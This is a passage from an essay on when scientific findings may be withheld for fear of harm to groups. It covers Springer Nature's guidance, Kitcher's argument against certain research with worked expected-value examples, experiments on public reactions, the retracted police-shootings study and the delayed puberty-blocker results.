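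The distinction between assumptions and results works reasonably well for the crime study, which the editor should publish with careful conclusions. But it makes the guidance nearly useless against the program for finding believers, because the program doesn't depend on a prejudiced assumption and its accuracy is a result. If editors must share results whatever they are, they would have to publish it. By reassuring critics who feared censorship, the publisher gave up most of the protection the document might have offered against persecution. An editor could still rely on the guidance's broader wording, but an author could quote the spokesperson in reply.

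Critics of the guidance might accept an exception for the program. Crable, Jussim and colleagues (2025) introduced the papers from the Los Angeles conference in *Censorship in the Sciences* and found no convincing case for censorship in them. But they would withhold a paper that explained in simple terms how to build a nuclear weapon, and they accept that other exceptions might exist if the harm were terrible enough. They do not say whether helping a government hunt a religious minority would qualify.

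### Refusals and retractions

No editor appears to have publicly cited the guidance as the reason for refusing or retracting a paper. This is only weak evidence that the guidance has had no effect, because Springer Nature treats correspondence between editors and authors as confidential by default, and a rejection becomes public only if the author talks about it. Authors may also have softened their conclusions or gone to other journals.

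The closest known case is a paper by the psychologist Michael Bailey, which the Springer Nature journal *Current Psychology* blocked. A member of the journal's editorial board resigned. The paper attacked Springer Nature for withdrawing an article on "rapid onset gender dysphoria", the disputed idea that some teenagers suddenly come to identify as transgender. Dreger (2025), in *Reporting Out from the “Censorship in STEM” Conference*, describes the case as proof that the danger was not just theoretical, but does not show that the editors invoked the guidance. They may equally have blocked the paper because it attacked their own company.

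The stated reasons for a retraction can be misleading. Zivony, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, describes three retracted papers that critics had called stigmatising. One relied on very low estimates of average intelligence in some African countries, another called women surgeons unprofessional for posting certain personal photographs, and the third linked body weight to dishonesty. The retraction notices mentioned only flaws in the methods. Zivony attributes this to the retraction guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which most large publishers follow and which do not list harmful effects as grounds for retraction. Editors who wanted to retract a harmful paper would have to find something else wrong with it, much as editors relied on consent forms with the Uyghur DNA studies.

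Authors have more freedom to withdraw a paper. Zivony also describes an American study that found no racial bias in fatal police shootings. Its authors withdrew it because people kept citing it as evidence that policing in general was unbiased. Other scientists had already argued that its analysis was invalid, so it is not a clear case of researchers withdrawing sound work because of how others used it.

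### Other publishers' rules

Springer Nature's rules on group harm are unusually detailed. Cambridge University Press's *Research Publishing Ethics Guidelines for Journals* (2023) have sections on research ethics and on freedom of expression, but no separate section on harm to groups. De Gruyter's *Publishing Ethics* emphasises academic freedom, editorial independence and compliance with COPE.

Journals that publish dangerous biology have developed more practical procedures. The American Society for Microbiology puts security checkboxes on its review forms, according to Science Editor, a periodical for journal editors. If a reviewer ticks one, an editor must assess the risk before deciding on the paper. *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* ask authors to say whether their work might be dual-use research of concern. Editors can then publish the paper unchanged,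 remove the harmful details or add a commentary, among other options. A psychology or computing journal could easily add a checkbox for methods that would help someone identify members of a persecuted group. Reviewers would catch the program for finding believers more reliably with this checkbox than with Springer Nature's four criteria.

### Letters from the US Justice Department

In spring 2025 the US government put direct pressure on American journals. Edward Martin, then the interim US attorney for the District of Columbia, wrote to the medical journal *CHEST* that more and more journals were "conceding that they are partisans in various scientific debates". He asked how it dealt with misinformation and competing viewpoints and what influence its funders had, with answers due by 2 May, according to WBHM's *Medical journals hit with threatening letters from Justice Department*.

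Several journals received similar letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* replied by defending its peer review and editorial independence, according to Eyewire News' *Medical journals cite harassment after increased scrutiny from Justice Department*. The full number of recipients became known only in September 2026, when the Justice Department released the letters in response to a public records request. *DOJ Official Queried a Dozen Journals on ‘Partisan’ Views in 2025* (Vergano, 2026) reported that the letters had gone to a dozen publications, including *Science*, *Pediatrics* and Springer Nature's *Nature Medicine*.

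In the letter to *CHEST*, a federal prosecutor asked the editors to account for their scientific judgment. The letter did not demand that the journal withdraw anything, and asking for more viewpoints is not the same as suppressing a finding. Still, the letter makes it easier to believe that a government would also use a journal's own rules against it. An official who already suspects a journal of partisanship could cite criterion IV as evidence, or could complain under criterion II about a study that embarrassed the government.

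American editors can refuse because the First Amendment protects them. Editors in many other countries have no such protection, and even in the United States a letter may make people cautious. In HealthDay's *Federal prosecutor questions medical journals over alleged bias*, the publishing consultant Kent Anderson predicted that journals might hesitate to publish an editorial on the health of transgender teenagers for fear that "somebody is going to knock on the door". No editor seems to have reported dropping an article because of the letters, but an editor who had dropped one would have little reason to announce it.

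## Whether withholding findings prevents harm

Springer Nature lets its editors refuse a paper if a substantial risk of harm outweighs the benefits, but it does not tell them how to compare the two. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed a way to do this in a 1997 article, "An Argument about Free Inquiry". He concluded that scientists sometimes have a moral duty not to investigate a question, even if the research itself would injure no one.

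Kitcher had in mind studies of whether women or racial minorities are naturally less able than other people. Such a study can be used to justify treating a group badly, as Nazi officials used theories of hereditary inferiority, but it does not help the police find anyone.

### Kitcher's argument

Kitcher (2001), in *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, restated the argument in detail. He imagines a society in which one group has worse lives than most people, partly because others used to believe that its members were naturally inferior. Hardly anyone says this in public any more, but many people still half believe it. Scientists then propose to study whether members of the group are less suited to some desirable role, such as a well-paid profession. Kitcher sets out five conditions:

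1. If people think the evidence supports the old belief, they will partly return to it. If they think the evidence contradicts it, what is left of the belief will hardly shrink.
2. If the belief spreads again, the group's lives will get worse, partly because the government will cut programmes that help its members. A finding of equality will bring them no notable improvement.
3. People give the old belief more credit than the evidence warrants.
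4. The evidence will probably be inconclusive, so that a careful reader would put the chance that the belief is true at about 50 per cent.
5. The bias is so strong that most people will treat this inconclusive evidence as near proof.

If all five hold, the group can expect to lose from the research and has no real prospect of gaining. Kitcher adds the moral premise that people should not do things that can be expected to harm those who are already worse off than others. It follows that scientists should not do the research.

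His evidence for the bias is historical: he argues that since the skull measurers of the nineteenth century, claims of natural inequality have repeatedly won wide acceptance until critics exposed their flaws, and then, after a pause, a new version has appeared. He has less evidence for the first two conditions, and admits that showing they hold in real disputes about race and sex would take a lot of detailed sociological work.

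### A worked example

Suppose a study will lower a group's welfare by 10 units if the public reads the result as unfavourable to the group, and raise it by 3 units if the public reads the result as favourable. If the chance of an unfavourable reading is 20 per cent, the study's expected value to the group is (0.8 × 3) − (0.2 × 10) = +0.4, so the group should, on balance, want the study done.

Now suppose that the public is biased and reads unclear results as adverse, which raises the chance of an adverse reading to 50 per cent. The expected value of the same study becomes (0.5 × 3) − (0.5 × 10) = −3.5. With these gains and losses, the study is harmful on average once that chance passes 3 in 13, or about 23 per cent, so a fairly small bias is enough to make it harmful. Kitcher expects a favourable result to gain the group almost nothing and an adverse reading to be very likely, which would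 bring the value close to −10.

All of these inputs are disputable. Kitcher may have set the gain from a favourable result too low. Evelyn Hooker's 1956 study, for example, helped end the classification of homosexuality as an illness. If a favourable result is worth 12 units instead of 3, the study has a positive value even when the chance of an adverse reading is 50 per cent. A group may also gain from an unwelcome finding if it serves as a warning, which was the defence given for the study of faces.

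How much harm a study causes depends on what people do after reading it, which is hard to predict. The chance that they will interpret it in a harmful way depends on both the evidence and the audience, and people who disagree about a study usually disagree about both.

The sum also gives doing no research a value of zero for the group. If prejudice is already common and no research counters it, the group is harmed either way. If doing no research has a value of −5, the study, at −3.5, is the better choice.

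An author who has already finished a study knows the result, so in deciding whether to publish it, she only has to guess how people will read it. But if she withholds it, someone may find out.

### Why Kitcher opposed a ban

Kitcher thought it would be wrong to turn this moral duty into a legal ban, because a ban would make the prejudice worse. If a society prohibited research on race and intelligence, people would conclude that the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth. He imagined a white child asking why nobody may study the subject. A plausible answer would be that everyone knows what the research would show. Supporters of the research could also present themselves as heirs of Galileo.

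He rejects the comparison with Galileo. Almost everyone then believed the sun went round the earth, so readers were biased against Galileo's conclusion. Someone who claims to have found natural differences between races contradicts what most academics say in public, but agrees with what many other people privately suspect.

Kitcher expected that cutting off public money for such research would backfire too, and he feared that even writing about its dangers might do so. He thought scientists had a duty to refrain from the research, but he expected most of those it applied to to reject it. Those most attracted to the subject would deny that earlier work was poor, or insist that their new method had solved the problem. His practical advice was to study when open debate leads people towards the truth and when it fails.

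### Replies to Kitcher

The philosophers Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse call Kitcher's proposal inadequate and suggest norms for how scientists should communicate controversial findings. In the worked example, the study would be worth doing if careful communication brought the chance of an adverse reading back down from 50 to 20 per cent. Kitcher could answer that a strong bias will survive careful wording, and nobody has measured how much difference good communication makes.

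Others think scientists can correct the bias themselves. *Two Millian Arguments*, a reply based on the work of the philosopher Helen Longino, proposes free criticism within the scientific community, which can expose the weaknesses of research on natural inequality without limiting anyone's speech. *Science, Biases, and the Threat of Global Pessimism* recommends including scientists with different interests and assumptions, so that a community does not accept a hypothesis merely because it suits its members. Both remedies should improve what journals publish. They would have less effect on voters and officials who read a newspaper summary, and Kitcher worried about these readers at least as much as about scientists.

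Hicks objects that Longino's approach misses what is wrong with racist and sexist science. He thinks the odious moral views of people who support such science are reason enough to marginalise them. That would justify marginalising someone like Robert Ritter, but it doesn't help with sound, well-intentioned work such as the Dutch population register or Gerald Hickey's list of highland leaders.

Nathan Cofnas defends the research that Kitcher wanted scientists to avoid. In *Research on group differences in intelligence* (2020), he argues that geneticists will soon identify many of the variants behind individual differences in intelligence, and that society should prepare for the possibility that these variants are distributed unevenly between populations. According to a summary by Brain in a Vat, he also thinks that refusing to acknowledge such differences would itself harm society.

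The objection is reasonable, but it does not show that the harm from silence is greater than the harm Kitcher describes. Researchers also dispute the scientific premise. The psychologists Ceci and Williams (2009) support free inquiry into the subject, but wrote that most researchers, themselves included, agreed that genes do not explain differences between groups. Inside Higher Ed (2020) reported that the editors who published Cofnas's article printed a note with it answering the criticisms they expected, including one about his use of highly contested evidence on race and intelligence.

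Ceci and Williams make a different case for publishing. They point out that folk theories of racial and sexual inferiority are older than any scientific study of them, and argue that censuring scientists does not end hatred. They also credit much of the field's progress to the wish to prove opponents wrong. Kitcher could accept that the folk theories came first, because he claims only that research can revive an old prejudice.

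Janet Kourany would go further than Kitcher. *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (Kourany 2016) starts from the fact that scientists have claimed for centuries that women are intellectually inferior to men and black people to white people. Other scientists have corrected these claims for just as long, but the claims keep returning. Kourany notes that everyone already accepts some limits on research, and she uses three of them to argue for tighter restrictions on studies of cognitive differences by race and gender.

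The history she describes is a good reason to doubt that debate alone will settle the matter. But it does not show that restrictions would work better, and Kitcher's worry about bans applies to any restriction the public can see. Her case also depends on how much harm publication does compared with the prejudice that would exist without it.

### Experiments on how people react

Few researchers have tested whether people react to unwelcome findings as badly as others fear. Cory Clark, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues did so in two experiments published in 2023, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Public May Overestimate Pushback Against Controversial Research Findings*.

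In the first, 983 people read excerpts from real studies that some readers might find offensive. One study reported no evidence of racial discrimination against minorities in police shootings. Others reported that female protégés benefit more from male mentors than from female ones, that thinking about Christian concepts increases racial prejudice, that children of same-sex parents do as well as other children, and that child sexual abuse does not cause severe and lasting harm to every victim. Participants also read about an invented study that described either liberals or conservatives as less tolerant.

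The researchers asked a third of the participants which of ten actions they would support in response to each finding. Some were helpful, such as paying for more research or for mentoring programmes, and others were harmful, such as discouraging young women scientists from approaching female mentors. The remaining participants estimated what percentage of American adults would support each action.

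People overestimated the first group's support for harmful actions and underestimated its support for helpful ones, though they correctly expected helpful actions to be more popular. Those who overestimated the harm most also tended to be more willing to censor research.

People may give generous answers when nothing depends on them, so the second experiment, with 882 participants and three findings, involved money. Those asked for their own views chose which causes should receive $100, and the researchers promised to pay every cause that a majority supported. Those asked to estimate other people's views could win one of five $100 gift cards for accuracy. The results were much the same as in the first experiment.

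This is useful evidence about one input to Kitcher's sum. It suggests that people who imagine how the public will react to a study tend to exaggerate the loss. Clark suspects that editors and reviewers make the same mistake, but the participants were members of the public, and she has not yet tested editors.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about persecution, because a government does not need majority support to act on a finding. If people expect 30 per cent of the public to support a measure against a minority and the true figure is 10 per cent, that is reassuring before a referendum, but not if the supporters include an interior minister who can act without a vote. The US Army did not ask for public approval before it used the census tables in 1942, and security officials needed only the names on Hickey's list to make their arrests.

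None of the findings in the experiments would have helped anyone identify members of a group, either. Participants reacted to general claims about mentors, parents or the police, so their reactions are no evidence of what a police force would do with a program for finding believers in a banned religion.

The results are also hard to use against Kitcher because he thinks people hold prejudices they disown in public, and someone who hides a prejudice from neighbours may hide it from a researcher too. Paying real money to the causes participants choose reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a participant can still choose the respectable cause and vote differently later.

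### Why scientists suppress findings

*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) defines scientific censorship as action to keep an idea from an audience for reasons other than low scientific quality. By this definition, an author who withholds her own sound result is censoring herself.

"Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists" argues that in democracies much of the suppression of research comes from scientists who want to protect themselves, their colleagues or vulnerable groups, and not from intolerant officials, as is usually assumed. In a survey of American university teachers that the paper cites, 34 per cent said that peers had pressed them to avoid controversial research, and 25 per cent were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. The survey also found that 91 per cent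 were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications, meetings, presentations or on social media, but this broader measure includes a good deal of ordinary tact.

FIRE had also recorded 64 cases since 2000 in which scholars targeted colleagues for their scholarship, nearly all involving concerns about harm. These cases show the reasons people gave, but they are weaker evidence of motives, because someone who dislikes a rival's conclusions can also call them dangerous. Clark and colleagues accept that several motives can operate at once.

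Critics of withholding findings are more persuasive about the harm it can do. If journals print studies that support a claim and reject equally good ones that contradict it, readers will believe the claim even when most of the evidence is against it. Governments may then spend money on programmes that do not work. The public may also stop trusting scientists. If respectable researchers avoid a subject, extremists may be the only people still writing about it.

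Several of the co-authors, including Steven Pinker, Bo Winegard and Michael Bailey, were critics of harm-based rules or had been in disputes over their own work. Darlow and Gray published a criticism of the paper, and Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) responded in *Reply to Darlow and Gray*. The 2023 paper's authors accept that the benefits of censorship may sometimes outweigh the costs, and they would consider withholding work that made nuclear war or a pandemic more likely. They do not discuss research that could help a government persecute a minority.

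Some critics of withholding findings complain mainly that hardly anyone checks whether the feared harm occurs. They suggest asking scientists to forecast the effects of controversial studies and comparing the forecasts with what happens. They would also compare retracting an inflammatory paper with leaving it in print beside a critical commentary. Until someone makes these comparisons, the best evidence comes from individual cases.

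### The retracted study of police shootings

In 2019 David Johnson, Joseph Cesario and three colleagues published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on fatal shootings by American police. They had spent more than 1,800 hours over three years collecting information about the officers involved in the 2015 shootings. They reported "no evidence of anti-Black or anti-Hispanic disparities across shootings", and wrote that white officers were no more likely than others to shoot members of minorities, according to Retraction Watch's *Authors of study on race and police killings ask for its retraction* (2020).

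Their data covered only people the police had killed, so it could not support the claim about white officers. Suppose white officers stop 1,000 black people and 9,000 white people, while black officers stop 5,000 of each, and each group of officers kills five black people and five white people. White officers then kill one in every 200 black people they stop, and black officers kill one in every 1,000. Data on deaths alone would not show this difference, because half of the people killed by each group are black. Researchers would also need data on the stops in which nobody died, and the United States has no complete national record of them.

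The political scientists Dean Knox and Jonathan Mummolo criticised the study on these lines. The journal rejected their critique, then accepted it on appeal and published it in January 2020, according to Princeton SPIA's *Research Briefs* (2020). Johnson and Cesario conceded that they could not support the claim about white officers, but maintained that their other findings stood. That spring they published a correction, which critics called "an opaque half measure" in Retraction Watch's *A study finding no evidence of racial bias in police shootings* (2020).

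Heather Mac Donald, a writer at the conservative Manhattan Institute, cited the study in testimony to Congress in September 2019 and again in the *Wall Street Journal* on 3 June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. A month later, Johnson and Cesario asked the journal that had published the study to retract it.

In *Statement on the retraction of "Officer characteristics and racial disparities"*, Cesario and Johnson (2020) explained on 6 July why they were retracting the article. They wrote that they had been careless in describing what their data showed, and that others had used the article to argue that black and white Americans were equally likely to be shot by police. They considered their data and statistics valid for the narrower question of who was killed by which officers, but "given continued misuse of the article", they preferred a retraction to more corrections.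 They gave Mac Donald's articles as examples of this misuse.

Conservative commentators saw this as surrender to political pressure. Within two days the authors had issued a new version that left out Mac Donald's name, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction of paper on police killings and race* (2020). They added that the decision had nothing to do with "mob" pressure, threats or dislike of the people citing them. Cesario said they had changed the text because readers were drawing the wrong conclusion. The change was smaller than it looked, because the new version still gave continued misuse as the reason for choosing a retraction over another correction.

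Mac Donald, in *I Cited Their Study, So They Disavowed It*, replied that she had quoted the study's conclusion word for word. She denied claiming that black and white Americans were equally likely to be shot, and argued that differences in violent crime explained the disparity. She predicted that researchers would now suppress any result that contradicted the idea of widespread police racism.

She has a point about the quotation. If a writer repeats a paper's mistaken claim, the fault lies mainly with the paper. But the paper's error also weakens her larger complaint. Johnson and Cesario had made a real mistake about what their data could show, and they could have justified the retraction on that ground alone. By also citing misuse of the study, they gave readers grounds to think they were withdrawing a sound result for political reasons.

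There is little sign that the retraction reduced the misuse the authors feared. It brought the study new attention, including a second article by Mac Donald in the *Wall Street Journal*. It also discredited the data on officers, which the authors described as the first comprehensive collection of its kind and which nobody had shown to be wrong. A corrected version, limited to claims the data could support, would have kept the data in use and left less room for accusations of censorship.

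### The delayed results on puberty blockers

Johanna Olson-Kennedy, a doctor at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, led a study of young people with gender dysphoria, which is distress at a mismatch between a person's gender identity and sex. The participants took puberty blockers, drugs that pause puberty. The study began in 2015 as part of a larger project that eventually received nearly $10 million from NIH.

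In October 2024 Olson-Kennedy told *The New York Times* that the children's mental health had not improved on the drugs, and that she had delayed publishing because she did "not want our work to be weaponized", according to the Washington Examiner's *Controversial suppressed paper on trans youth procedures is finally published*. The Washington Times reported that she feared opponents would use the results to argue against prescribing blockers at all. By then 22 states had banned such drugs for minors. Supporters say the bans protect children from unproven treatment, while critics say they deny children care they need.

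In the newspaper's article, as quoted in Zaksheske's *Researcher Withheld Study Results On Puberty-Blockers*, Olson-Kennedy also said that she intended to publish and that cuts in NIH funding had slowed the team down. She blamed politics for the cuts, which NIH denied. Erin in the Morning's *Fact Check* defended her, noting that the team had already published several other studies from the project. These included a 2023 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper on hormone treatment, which the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to NIH Director Bertagnolli* (2024) cites. The team was therefore not hiding the whole project, but those papers did not answer the question about blockers.

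She explained the results by saying that the children were "in really good shape" when the study began, which would leave little room for improvement. The House Oversight Committee's *Letter to NIH on withholding research* (2024) objected that this conflicted with a paper her team had published in 2020. Both accounts of the children's condition could be partly right, because a group's average can be normal while many of its members are in serious distress. Readers could not judge this while the results were unpublished.

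The team posted the results online as a preprint in May 2025. *Mental and Emotional Health of Youth after 24 months* covers 94 young people aged 8 to 16. Their depression and emotional health did not change significantly over two years, and the group's averages never reached a range that would worry a doctor. The authors thought puberty blockers had probably prevented a decline, because older teenagers with gender dysphoria often have poor mental health.

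Kurt Miceli of Do No Harm, a group that opposes gender transition for minors, told the Washington Examiner that this explanation "resembles a hypothesis rather than a definitive finding". The criticism is fair because everyone in the analysis had started blockers, so there was no untreated group for comparison. But the lack of a comparison group also undermines Miceli's own claim that the data show no benefit, since stable mental health could mean that the drugs did nothing or that they prevented a decline.

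Newer evidence has not settled the question. A study of insurance claims from more than 230,000 young people, published in July 2026, linked puberty blockers to far fewer suicidal thoughts among transgender youths (Ellerton, 2026, *Study Finds Puberty Blockers Can Prevent Suicide Among Transgender Teens*). The researchers cautioned that other differences between the groups, such as family support, might explain the association.

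The delay kept relevant evidence from people making decisions, including doctors and parents choosing treatments. When Senator Rand Paul demanded the project's records in late 2024, he noted in the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Dr. Paul Demands Answers on Taxpayer-Funded Puberty Blockers Study* that the Supreme Court was considering a case that depended partly on whether such treatments work. The US health department published a 400-page review critical of these treatments on 1 May 2025, about two weeks before the preprint appeared. Had the results come out earlier, both sides could have debated the data before these decisions were made.

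The delay also gave critics a second argument. If the team had published promptly, critics could have said that blockers did not improve mental health. After the delay, they could add that a leading supporter of the treatment had known this and kept quiet. Singal wrote that people who followed the field had long speculated about the missing study. Republican senators opened an inquiry in December 2024.

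Suspicion persisted after the delayed results were released. In August 2026, a conservative watchdog obtained the project's final report to NIH, according to Lucas (2026) in *NIH-Funded Study Finds Puberty Blockers Failed to Improve Youth Mental Health*. Like the preprint, the report described mental health as stable, and it added that suicidality had fallen over the two years. The next day, MacKinnon (2026), in *Taxpayers paid $9.6 million for a gender ideologue's puberty-blocker study*, presented the results as hidden by Olson-Kennedy, although the preprint had been public for 15 months.

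Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any new restrictions. But 22 states had already acted without the study, so it would have added little to what legislators could do.

An author in Olson-Kennedy's position has to consider the chance of being found out. Suppose that publishing an unwelcome result at once would reduce a group's welfare by 4 units, while withholding it would do no harm if it stayed secret but would reduce welfare by 10 units if it became known. Withholding is then better only if the chance of discovery is below 40 per cent. A result is unlikely to stay secret for long when the study is publicly funded, involves 94 families and a team of researchers, and reports regularly to a government agency.
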